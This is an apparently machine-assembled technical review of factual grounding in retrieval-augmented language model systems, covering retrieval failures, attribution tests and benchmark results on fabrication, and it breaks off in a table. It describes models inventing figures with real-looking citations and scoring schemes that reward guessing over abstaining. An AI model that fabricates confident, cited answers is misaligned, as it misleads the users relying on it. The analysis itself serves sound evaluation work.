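# Enforcing Factual Grounding in Retrieval-Augmented Language Model Systems

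## What it means for an answer to be grounded in its sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and passes them to a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which writes an answer from them. Organisations use RAG to answer questions from manuals, court judgments, medical records and other material that a general-purpose model may not have been trained on. They also hope it will reduce fabrication, in which the model makes up a fact, a source or a quotation. It often does, but nothing in the basic design forces the model to use the passages, or to use only them.

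Suppose an employee asks a company's travel-policy assistant for the daily meal limit in Japan, and the search returns two passages. Passage S1 reads "Meals on domestic trips: up to $60 a day." Passage S2 reads "Limits for international trips are set by the regional office." The model replies "$75 a day [S2]."

Neither passage contains the number 75, but the reply has the right format and cites a real passage about international trips. An employee in a hurry would have little reason to doubt it.

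### Where errors enter

Before anyone asks a question, the documents have to be indexed. *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure: software cuts each document into chunks, an embedding model turns every chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a database stores both. According to *RAGSmith* (Kartal, Kose and colleagues, 2025), chunks are typically 200 to 512 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and they often overlap so that a cut does not lose information. Leung, Belbahri and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline like those in industrial use and catalogued its mistakes in *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*. In one case, a bad cut had removed the sentence about a holiday company's new online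 booking platform, and the system answered that the platform was "not specified". In the travel policy, a bad cut could separate "up to $60 a day" from the words "domestic trips".

When a question arrives, the software embeds it in the same way and retrieves the chunks whose numbers are closest to it. A second model often re-ranks the results. Suppose the Tokyo office's meal limits are in a memo in the database headed "per diem rates". If the search ranks that memo too low, the model receives only S1 and S2. Leung and colleagues saw this happen with a question about which of two defendants had the longer sentence. The search found the chunk with the eight-year sentence, but the re-ranker put it below the cut-off, and the system named the defendant sentenced to four years.

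Next the software assembles the prompt from the instructions, the question, and the labeled passages. Models accept a limited amount of text at once, so a passage that the search finds may be left out of the prompt, which Barnett and colleagues count as a separate failure. Length limits have loosened since 2024, but a builder may still cut passages because irrelevant ones make the model's answers less accurate.

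Eight of the sixteen error types that Leung and colleagues list occur in the next step, when the model generates an answer, though this does not show how often each type occurs. When asked for a company's total liabilities, which the documents did not give, their system subtracted an acquisition, a financing round and an investment from $150 million, added a restructuring, and reported $85 million. When asked how much another company had raised in December 2018, it replied that the company had raised nothing. The documents did not contain this information, so the system should have abstained, which means declining to answer because the evidence is missing or too weak.

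In the last step, delivery, software extracts the answer from the model's output, turns source labels such as "S2" into links, and displays the result. A link can lead to the wrong document, and formatting can drop a sentence that qualified a number.

Many errors in the early steps produce answers that are wrong but faithful to the text the model received. The answer "Not specified", for example, accurately reported the contents of a damaged chunk. Comparing an answer with the retrieved text cannot reveal these errors, and it cannot reveal errors in the source document itself. Leung and colleagues do not include incorrect source documents in their catalogue of causes.

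### Grounded and true

A claim is one statement in an answer that a reader can check by itself. It is grounded if the retrieved text supports it, even if the text is false, and unsupported if the text does not, even if the claim is true. Two claims from the travel assistant are enough to produce all four combinations of grounded or unsupported and true or false.

| Claim | Retrieved text | Facts at the company | Result |
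|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic meals: up to $60 a day | S1 gives this limit | The limit is still $60 | Grounded and true |
| Domestic meals: up to $60 a day | S1 gives this limit | Finance raised it to $70 and nobody updated the index | Grounded and false |
| Meals in Japan: $75 a day | No figure for Japan | The Tokyo office did set $75 | Unsupported and true |
| Meals in Japan: $75 a day | No figure for Japan | The Tokyo office set $90 | Unsupported and false |

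The two rows in each pair differ only in the outside world, so software with access only to the passages cannot distinguish the true row from the false one. It can, at least in principle, distinguish the first pair from the second. A builder can therefore hope to enforce grounding, but truth also depends on whoever maintains the documents. In the third row, the employee got a correct answer by luck. Nothing connected the model's number to the Tokyo office's decision, and the same process could as easily have produced $75 for an office that allows $40.

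Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) formalize the distinction in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text and c a claim, and write R ⊨ c when R gives sufficient evidence for c. A faithfulness test flags an answer if any of its claims lacks sufficient evidence in R (R ⊭ c). A factual-correctness test flags it only if R contradicts a claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or a specific, verifiable claim is false. The two tests give different results for the third row.

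They focus on general-knowledge benchmarks, where R is a short list of accepted answers and the faithfulness test wrongly penalises correct elaborations. They compared automatic labels with human labels on 900 answers. For most combinations of judging model and answering model, agreement with the human labels rose when the judge's prompt asked about factual correctness instead of faithfulness. They note that faithfulness is often the intended target in RAG. A builder who uses a model as a judge therefore has to specify which of the two it should test, because the prompt's wording affects the verdicts.

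The formula also distinguishes contradicting a source from adding to it. "Domestic meals: up to $80 a day" contradicts S1. "$75 a day in Japan" adds a figure that S2 does not specify, so it contradicts nothing. Researchers call contradictions intrinsic hallucinations and additions extrinsic hallucinations. A check that only looks for contradictions would pass the Japan reply.

Some additions come from the model's training. *Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) classes contradicting the supplied text, ignoring it, and inventing content beyond it as failures of faithfulness, and notes that retrieved evidence may conflict with what a model learned in pretraining. A model that has seen many published travel policies can easily produce a plausible meal allowance for Japan, but its training is the wrong source for this company's allowance.

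"Hallucination" is a poor name for what the builder wants to prevent, because researchers disagree about what it covers, and some definitions exclude answers that are failures for a policy assistant. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) define it in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* as a confident incorrect response, and found that only 35% of the hallucination papers they audited used a definition of that kind. Their definition would exclude a figure of $75 that the model guessed correctly. *HalluLens* (2025) defines the word in terms of consistency with the user's input and the training data, which would also exclude a figure that the model reproduced accurately from its training data.

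### Attributable to Identified Sources

The standard test people use to judge whether a source supports a sentence is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023). A sentence s from the system passes if an ordinary reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, "According to P, s," where P is the part of the document collection that the system offers as its source.

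Sentences in a conversation usually depend on context, so the definition first requires writing them out in full. "$75 a day" makes no claim until the reader knows the question. Its full version, which linguists call an explicature, is "The daily meal limit for trips to Japan is $75." That sentence fails when "According to S2" is added in front of it. "According to S2, the regional office sets the limit for trips to Japan" passes, provided that Japan is abroad for the employee who is asking. A sentence that has no clear meaning even in context fails without being checked against the source.

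Human raters follow the same order. They first see the answer and the conversation without the source and judge whether they understand the answer, because a reader who has the source tends to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out without noticing. Then they see the source and judge whether it supports everything in the answer. One unsupported part fails the whole answer. Summaries were rated as a whole partly because two statements can each be supported and still mislead together, for instance by putting events in the wrong order.

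AIS permits some inference. Rashkin and colleagues give the example of a source that lists the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. To accept the claim, a reader has to add the times, know which films make up the trilogy, and assume that the claim is about the theatrical editions. The same issue would arise if the travel assistant answered, "A three-day domestic trip: up to $180 for meals." Most people would accept that answer. AIS refers to "a chosen level of confidence" without setting the threshold, so a builder has to decide in advance how much inference to allow.

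People usually agree when they apply the test. Five trained raters judged each answer, and across four datasets any two of them gave the same verdict on attribution in 88 to 92% of cases. Two of the paper's authors, rating a small sample as experts, were stricter. They objected, for example, to an answer that credited John Mayer with creating a charity fund, because the matching sentence in the document gave only the surname "mayer". So even careful readers disagree about grounding in perhaps one case in ten, and there is little reason to expect an automatic check to remove that ambiguity.

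The same study tested the datasets' human-written reference texts, and many failed. The article fully supported 54% of the news summaries that raters could understand. In a set of conversations about Wikipedia articles, the figure was 16%. One reference answer dated the musical *Carousel* to 1945, a year that did not appear in the passage. People don't stay strictly within a source by default either. Probably nobody had told these writers to do so, and some were trying to be engaging instead.

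AIS is designed to leave truth and source quality to other measures. An answer supported by S1 passes even if S1 is out of date. An irrelevant answer can also pass. For example, "Domestic meals: up to $60 a day [S1]" is fully attributable but doesn't help the employee travelling to Japan.

### What the builder can change

Lewis and colleagues introduced the term retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) in 2020 for a system whose retriever and generator learned together. The typical builder today trains neither. The builder's software sends a prompt through a programming interface to a provider's model, called the underlying model, and gets text back. The builder has no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Barnett and colleagues compare RAG with fine-tuning, meaning further training on one's own data, which requires somebody to manage or serve the resulting model.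 With RAG, the builder can use the same model with a new set of documents without changing its weights. The builder still controls the documents, the index, the search, the prompt, and whatever happens to the output before the user sees it.

One strategy is to rely on the underlying model. Developers train their models to some degree to admit when they lack an answer, and the system's builder adds instructions. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) uses typical instructions in its grounding test, such as "Answer the question using only the information provided in the context." This strategy takes only a few lines of prompt and adds no separate check that could reject a good answer. It can also take account of what the passages mean. Given S2, a capable model can report that the regional office sets the limit and add that the passages give no figure, which is the best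 reply available. When the provider releases a better model, the system improves with little effort from the builder.

An instruction to use only the sources makes a grounded answer more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Barnett and colleagues saw models ignore a plain request for a table or a list, which is far easier to follow than a ban on outside knowledge. In December 2025, the best of fifteen models scored 74.2% on Cheng and colleagues' grounding test, which also marks down answers that don't address the request. When a model does make a false claim, it writes the claim and the citation in the same confident style, so nothing in the output marks the failure.

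The other strategy adds constraints and checks that work whether or not the model follows its instructions. A structural constraint is a rule on the form of the output that software enforces, such as a fixed list of permitted source identifiers. A validator is a program or second model that accepts or rejects all or part of an answer before the user sees it. This strategy makes some failures impossible instead of merely rare. For example, if the software accepts only the identifiers of retrieved passages, no user will see a citation to a passage that does not exist.

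But that guarantee covers only form, and S2 passes because it is on the list. Whether S2 supports the $75 figure is a question of entailment. A passage entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the passage is true. A validator that judges entailment is usually a model that makes its own errors, so it will let some unsupported claims through and block some good answers. Every check also takes time and money.

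Most builders will combine the two approaches, and the difficulty is deciding how much to rely on each. For errors at the generation step, Leung and colleagues recommend both prompt engineering and validation of the finished answer. Kartal and colleagues ran an automated search over 46,080 possible pipelines in six subject areas and found that a step that reviews and revises the draft after generation was consistently among the strongest components. The winning pipelines beat a plain one by 3.8% on average, but this is weak evidence about grounding because it measures the effect of whole pipelines, and the score mixed search quality with general answer quality. A revision step is also something of a hybrid, since it runs after generation but still depends on a model to find the mistake.

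A few lines of code could search passage S2 for the number 75, fail to find it and block the Japan reply. But the same code would accept "$60 a day [S1]", which wrongly applies the domestic limit to Japan, and reject "$180 for a three-day domestic trip [S1]", which is correct.

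## Why a model trained for honesty still fabricates

The travel assistant would not have needed a check if its underlying model had replied that the passages give no figure for Japan. Developers train models to give such replies, and some models now abstain on most questions they cannot answer. But this training only makes fabrication less likely, and the documents, the user's question and the prompt can each make it more likely again.

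### What post-training changes

Developers build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a large collection of text. In post-training, developers adjust it to work as an assistant, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce such answers.

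A builder who cannot retrain the model still benefits from post-training, because post-trained models follow instructions better and many abstain more. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered almost every question and got more than three quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often abstained.

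A builder can't tell from an average fabrication rate whether a particular answer is grounded. A model writes by giving each possible next token a probability, and post-training shifts those probabilities. If post-training makes "The passages give no figure" 99 times as likely as an invented amount, one answer in a hundred would still contain an invented amount. Some builders have the software always take the most likely token, but a small change in the question can change which token that is. Kim and colleagues found that many errors disappeared when they reworded the question without adding information, while others survived every rewording they tried.

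### Why guessing pays

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining produces fabrications and that the usual way of scoring models keeps them alive. Spelling has patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays have none, so a thousand known birthdays are no help with the next one. To make this precise, the paper treats the model as a classifier that sorts statements into valid and invalid, on a test set with equal numbers of valid statements and random errors. It then proves that

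err ≥ 2 × err_c − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, and err_c is the share of test statements that it sorts wrongly. |V|/|E| is the ratio of valid statements to plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the actual frequencies. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. Pretraining also tends to keep δ small. If the training data don't include the birthday, the model sorts dates about as well as a coin toss, which puts err_c near 1/2 and err near 1. In a simplified setting, the paper also shows that a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that occur exactly once in its training data. If 20% of birthdays occur once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

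The Tokyo office's meal limit is an even worse case, since it probably never appeared in the training data. The bound applies to calibrated, pretrained models and doesn't make fabrication inevitable. A program that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never fabricate, and post-training could in principle move a model a long way toward that behavior.

Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks hold back progress against fabrication because most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. If two models have the same knowledge and only one guesses when unsure, the one that guesses gets the higher score. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth gave partial credit, but under its rubric, "I don't know" could still score lower than a passable answer containing fabrications.

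Their remedy is to subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the model should have before it answers. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than t. With t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) A guess at 60% confidence is therefore worth 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, and the model should abstain. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the same guess is worth +0.6.

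| Chance that the guess is right | No penalty | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.6 | −3.0 |
| 80% | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

A builder can use the rule in reverse to set a confidence threshold from the harm an error does. If one wrong meal limit does as much harm as three correct ones do good, the assistant should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. The builder can also state the penalty in the prompt, as the 2026 version recommends for benchmarks. This depends on the model estimating its chance of being right reasonably well, and post-training can make that estimate worse. GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining and much less so after reinforcement learning. Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a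 talk about the same work, blames this on training that penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error.

The arithmetic is hard to dispute, but the claim that benchmark scoring explains why fabrication persists is less secure, because neither version of the paper compares otherwise identical models trained under the two scoring rules. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, concedes that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. The 2026 paper does show that the incentive exists. In its experiment, four leading models answered each SimpleQA question twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. Every model made fewer errors but also lost accuracy, so a developer who competes on accuracy has a reason to leave such a step out. Human feedback may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer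 fluent, confident answers to hedged ones, and that RLHF passes this preference on to the model.

### How reluctant a model can become

Some developers have made a lot of progress despite these incentives. The clearest evidence comes from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a benchmark of difficult factual questions on law, health, business, software and other subjects. The model gets no documents or search tool, so the benchmark measures how readily it makes something up when it doesn't know the answer.

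Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not answer correctly, including those it got partly right or declined. A rate of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of the model's answers are wrong. At launch in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate, at 26% or 28% (the announcement prints both). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate more than three times as high. All but three of the models gave more wrong answers than correct ones.

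Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version, has 3,000 questions. It lists Google's Gemini 4 Argon with the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with the highest accuracy, 68%. A compilation of the results gives more exact figures for both models, which can be used to calculate the number of wrong answers per 100 questions.

| Per 100 questions | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
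|---|---|---|
| Correct | 48.3 | 68.4 |
| Not correct | 51.7 | 31.6 |
| Hallucination rate | 4.3% | 70.0% |
| Wrong (rate × not correct) | 2.2 | 22.1 |
| Declined or partly correct | 49.5 | 9.5 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | 46.1 | 46.3 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | 41.6 | 2.0 |

Artificial Analysis also publishes a net score, which is correct answers minus wrong ones. Fable's net score is 46, which confirms its 22 wrong answers. Argon's accuracy figure comes only from the compilation, but with a 4% hallucination rate, Argon can give at most about 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy.

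The two models have nearly equal net scores, but their scores differ widely for a builder who weighs an error three times as heavily as a correct answer. Fable's broader knowledge also does little for the travel assistant, because no general-purpose model learned this company's allowances in training. The assistant needs a model that declines when it has no source, and Argon declines or gives only a partial answer to about half of these questions.

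This is good evidence for builders who would rather rely on the model than on external checks. Google's rate fell from above three quarters to 4% in about a year. The comparison is rough because the new version of the test dropped questions that had become too easy, but that is unlikely to explain such a large fall. The incentives have started to change too. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, Artificial Analysis' widely cited overall index now gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on these questions and 5% to avoiding hallucination. With those weights, a model with Argon's scores gains from one more guess only if the guess has at least about an even chance of being right.

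AA-Omniscience tests models without documents, though. A model that declines a tax law question when it has nothing to read may still read too much into a passage that almost answers it, so its rate on this benchmark cannot be used as its error rate when documents are supplied.

### When memory competes with the passages

A model's parametric memory is what it absorbed in training, which is stored in its parameters, or weights. Experiments on conflicts between this memory and a supplied document have given very different results. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts Longpre and colleagues (2021), whose models answered from memory about 47% of the time, with Xie and colleagues (2024), whose models followed the document about 96% of the time. The results probably differ because Longpre and colleagues replaced names in existing passages, which left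 the text slightly incoherent, while Xie and colleagues used fluent new passages.

Jeripity Venkata's own experiment used 450 questions, mostly about who directed, wrote or made a work. For each question, software produced a sentence with a false answer, such as one crediting David Nutter with a film by Gus Trikonis. Five models answered the questions with this sentence placed in front. In another condition, the model first answered from memory, and the user then presented the sentence as a new source that disagreed. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model adopted the false answer.

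| Model | Sentence shown with the question | Sentence shown after the model had answered | Same, for the best-known third of subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 71.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 71.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 94.5 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 43.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 53.8 |

When the document came first, four of the five models almost always followed it. Builders want this when the documents are right, but an outdated document will also override a correct memory. When a model had already committed to an answer, it relied on its memory more often, especially for well-known subjects. A chat assistant creates this situation if it answers the first message from memory and searches only when the user objects, so the software should search before the model's first answer. These results come from one author's preprint, which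 used single synthetic sentences in place of real documents, and Jeripity Venkata warns that such findings don't transfer reliably to working RAG systems.

Memory can also distort an answer without replacing it. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) gave models the same reasoning tasks in familiar and fictitious versions. When a model failed on the fictitious version, it rarely gave the real-world answer it might have memorised. A builder who tries to detect interference from memory by searching the output for well-known facts will therefore miss most of these errors.

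### Gaps and false premises

In all of Jeripity Venkata's prompts, the document contained an answer, even if it was false. Passage S2 contains none. It covers international trips, mentions limits, and names the office that sets them, but leaves out the number. Pretraining teaches a model to continue text plausibly, and "$75 a day" is a very plausible continuation. Something similar probably happened when the system that Leung and colleagues tested put together total liabilities of $85 million from nearby but unsuitable figures. A passage close to the question can be more dangerous than an empty search result because it supplies the vocabulary for a convincing answer and a real source to cite.

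Jeripity Venkata cites an experiment in which six models answered questions correctly from memory, then received the same questions with a passage attached. The models disregarded their correct answers in more than 60% of cases, whether or not the passage was relevant.

The user's question can also introduce false claims. An employee might ask, "Why did the Tokyo office cut its meal limit to $75?" when the passages mention neither a cut nor a figure. A helpful-sounding reply about cost savings would accept both the cut and the figure. Kim and colleagues compare such errors to a well-known human one. People asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark tend to answer "two", even though they know it was Noah. The researchers also note that models tend to elaborate on a flawed premise to keep the text coherent, so one false assumption can lead to a whole paragraph based on it.

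Jeripity Venkata's first condition suggests how strong this tendency is. The false sentence was in the user's message, unlabeled and directly before the question, so it looked exactly like the user's own claim. The models went along with it 85 to 99% of the time. A builder can label the passages and the question separately, but the model still reads both as parts of one text.

### Why an instruction is only a request

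Many builders try to deal with these problems by telling the model to use only the context. In one respect this works very well. When Jeripity Venkata repeated 100 of the questions with a prompt that limited the model to the document and added "Do not use any prior knowledge," all five models followed the document 100% of the time. (The note to another table gives rates of 91% or more for subgroups, perhaps because the 100% figure leaves out replies that gave neither answer.) For a builder who mainly worries about memory overriding a clear passage, adding one line to the prompt may bring the most benefit for the effort.

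An instruction to rely on the retrieved passages can't force the model to comply, because it reaches the model as more text to take into account. The model's memory is spread through the same weights that process the passages, so the prompt can't turn it off. Researchers have looked inside the model for a way to control which source it uses. Some of its attention heads, which are components that carry information from one part of the text to another, seem to favour the passages, and others seem to favour memory. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) summarises research reporting that heads can change roles when the conflict changes slightly, so adjusting a single head may not steer the model reliably. The typical builder also has no access to the heads.

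How well a model complies also depends on the instruction. When Jeripity Venkata told the models to use their own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, GPT-5.5 still adopted the false answer on 6% of the questions, Claude on 8%, Gemini on 12%, Llama on 51% and DeepSeek on 71%. All five had complied fully with the opposite instruction, so compliance with one prompt is weak evidence of compliance with another.

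Instructions to abstain also require the model to detect that it lacks the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates. Similarly, to follow "Use only the context" when the context is S2, the model has to recognise that a passage on the right subject doesn't contain the answer. If it fails to, it can write "$75 a day [S2]" and appear to follow the instruction.

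A model that passes 100 out of 100 independent trials could still have a true failure rate as high as 3%, at the 95% confidence level. For an assistant that answers 10,000 questions a day, that would be up to 300 failures a day. Even this estimate holds only if the trials resemble the employees' real questions.

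## Measuring how often the model departs from its sources

Four public tests give models documents or a search tool and count how often the models' answers go beyond the sources. The failure rates run from about 1% to more than 80%, but both the models and the tests' definitions of failure differ a lot.

### Summaries and long answers

Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, ranks models by how faithfully they summarise. In late 2025 it replaced its original 1,000 articles with about 7,700 new ones, ranging from news stories to an electronic device's manual and up to 32,000 tokens long. Vectara instructs each model to use only the passage, infer nothing, and leave out its own knowledge. If the passage is unusable, the model should decline with a fixed sentence. Vectara's own detector then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and any summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.

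At launch, Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did best, with hallucinations in 3.3% of its summaries. The much more capable Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were all above 10%. Rates were much higher than on the old articles and rose with the length and difficulty of the text. The rate depends on the documents as well as the model, so a builder can't look up a single error rate for a model.

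This test is stricter than AIS because it bans inference, so some of the failures may be inferences that a builder would accept, such as inferring a total of $180 from a price of $60 a day for three days.

FACTS Grounding v2, the grounding test from Cheng and colleagues, requires longer and more varied answers. Each prompt contains a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a question or a request for a summary or rewrite, and an instruction to use only the document. The test reuses the 1,719 prompts from the first version (Google DeepMind, 2024). Two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, judge every answer. An answer fails if it contains a single unsupported claim, and the score averages the two judges' results. In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.2%, GPT-5 69.6% and OpenAI's older o3 36.2%, each with a margin of error of about two points.

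A model could do well on such a test by being vague. If a user asks why revenue fell in the third quarter, "The company faced challenges" is probably grounded but useless. The judges therefore also check whether an answer addresses the request, and an inadequate answer fails even if everything in it is supported. So o3 didn't necessarily make something up in the 64% of its answers that failed. Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate and reports them separately, so a model that declines difficult documents can look better on Vectara's leaderboard and worse on FACTS.

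The judges also make many mistakes. Cheng and colleagues compared them with human raters on 320 answers, and the published precision and recall are enough to calculate the counts.

| | Accepted by Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accepted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 252 answers that humans rated grounded | 210 | 183 |
| 68 answers that humans rated ungrounded | 35 | 22 |

Gemini accepted about half of the ungrounded answers, and GPT-5 rejected more than a quarter of the grounded ones. A judge that accepted every answer would have agreed with the humans 79% of the time, more often than either model, but it would have caught no errors. If the judges made mistakes at these rates on the leaderboard, a model whose answers were all adequate and grounded would score only about 78%, and a model with no grounded answers could score about 42%. These estimates are rough because the sample included only 68 ungrounded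 answers. But they suggest that the best models are closer to the highest score the test allows than 74.2% makes them appear, and that large differences between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

### Questions the documents cannot answer

In both tests, the document usually contains what the model needs. The travel assistant, by contrast, failed because its passages did not contain the figure. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested this kind of failure without a judging model.

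Roig's method, RIKER, starts with a database of invented facts. Software inserts these facts into templates to create documents, and generates questions from the same database. Because the database determines what the documents contain, a program can score the model's answers. Some questions are about people or things that appear nowhere in the documents, and others about a detail missing from a particular document. The fabrication rate is the share of these unanswerable questions that the model gets wrong, usually by inventing an answer.

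The study tested 35 models at up to three document lengths, with eight runs at each of four temperatures, and processed 172 billion tokens in total. Temperature controls how often a model picks something other than the most likely next token. The table uses each model's lowest fabrication rate at each length. The last column, calculated from Roig's results, includes the same 11 models at every length.

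| Total length of the documents | Models tested | Lowest rate | Models below 10% | Median of the 11 models tested at all lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 tokens | 35 | 1.2% | 7 | 23% |
| 128,000 tokens | 26 | 3.2% | 5 | 22% |
| 200,000 tokens | 11 | 10.3% | 0 | 41% |

Roig concludes that fabrication rises steeply with context length, but the median in the last column hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, then nearly doubled at 200,000. No model tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%, although four of the five best models at 128,000 weren't tested at the longer length. The increase also varied enormously between models. Across the three lengths, GLM 4.6 went from 7% to 14% to 70%, while Qwen3 Next 80B went from 7% to 8% to 10%. A builder who plans to use a long prompt should test the model at that length.

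Many RAG prompts are much shorter. Ten chunks of 512 tokens come to about 5,000 tokens, so even Roig's shortest setting may be harder than a typical assistant's task. But the table uses the best temperature for each model, which a builder may not have found. Setting the temperature to zero, as is commonly advised, wasn't a reliable safeguard, since a higher setting gave less fabrication in 48 of 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. At 200,000 tokens, a temperature of zero also made some models repeat themselves until they hit the output limit.

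Answering correctly from a document and declining when the answer is missing are separate abilities, so a test with only answerable questions can miss large differences in how often models fabricate. When a single document contained the answer, GLM 4.5 Air got it right 91% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 90%. When no document contained it, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B 50%.

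These rates apply only to unanswerable questions. If one question in ten has no answer in the documents and the model fabricates answers to 25% of those, the fabrications make up 2.5% of all replies. All 35 models were open-weight, and many have since been superseded. The study's only author also designed the benchmark, and its documents were made from templates, so they are tidier than a company's real files. The study is good evidence that models differ widely in this ability, but it doesn't give current error rates for the commercial models that most builders use.

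### The same questions with and without sources

A test of how much sources help has to ask the same model the same questions with and without them. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) does this with web search. Its 950 opening questions cover law, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. A second model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims.

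For the three subjects other than programming, the judge extracts claims from each answer, looks up the cited sources and reads them in full where it can, including PDFs. A claim fails if the reference is wrong or the source doesn't support the claim. On a sample of about 120 claims, the judge agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about references and 88% about content. For programming, the judge looks for invented packages and functions and grades each answer as a whole. The table gives failure rates in percent.

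| | GPT-5.2 Thinking, no search | GPT-5.2 Thinking, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved Claude's average failure rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. But it made no clear difference for GPT-5.2 on law or Claude on programming, where failure rates rose slightly.

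On the research questions, wrong references fell with search from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2 and from 38.6% to 7.0% for Claude. Content that the source did not support fell from 73.8% to 51.6% for GPT-5.2 and from 83.9% to 29.5% for Claude. So GPT-5.2 with search usually cited a real paper, but about half the time the paper didn't support the claim. This kind of failure, also seen in "$75 a day [S2]", is harder for a reader to notice than a reference that doesn't exist.

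Fan and colleagues note that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, so they sometimes cited papers whose details they couldn't check. A RAG system should do better in this respect because it puts the text in the prompt. The questions were also deliberately difficult, and the models could answer from memory as well as from the web. The rates are therefore a poor guide to how a policy assistant would perform, but the comparison is good evidence that access to sources corrects errors in references more reliably than errors in content.

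Cheng and colleagues' results also suggest that access to sources greatly reduces errors, although they used different questions to test models with and without search. Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers to about 56% of their difficult factual questions when working from memory, and to about 10% of another difficult set when it had a search tool. The figures for GPT-5 were 31% and 13%.

### Whether caution without documents carries over

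The most recent figures suggest that builders can't choose a model by its results on AA-Omniscience, which tests models without documents. The compilation that gives exact AA-Omniscience scores for Gemini 4 Argon comes from a vendor and also lists hallucination rates from Vectara's board.

| | AA-Omniscience, no documents | Vectara, article supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | 12.1% |
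| GPT-6 Astra | 49.8% | 8.7% |

The Vectara figures come only from the compilation. If they are right, the model that guesses far less without documents adds more unsupported material when given a document. The 3.4-point gap is too large to be chance with about 7,700 articles, though the automated detector might respond differently to the two models' writing styles.

Two models are too few to settle the matter, but Cheng and colleagues tested 15 with and without documents. Their figures are enough to calculate a closed-book hallucination rate roughly as Artificial Analysis does, by dividing wrong answers by all answers that weren't correct. Six of the models show the range of rates.

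| | Hallucination rate without documents | FACTS Grounding score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 20% | 58.3% |
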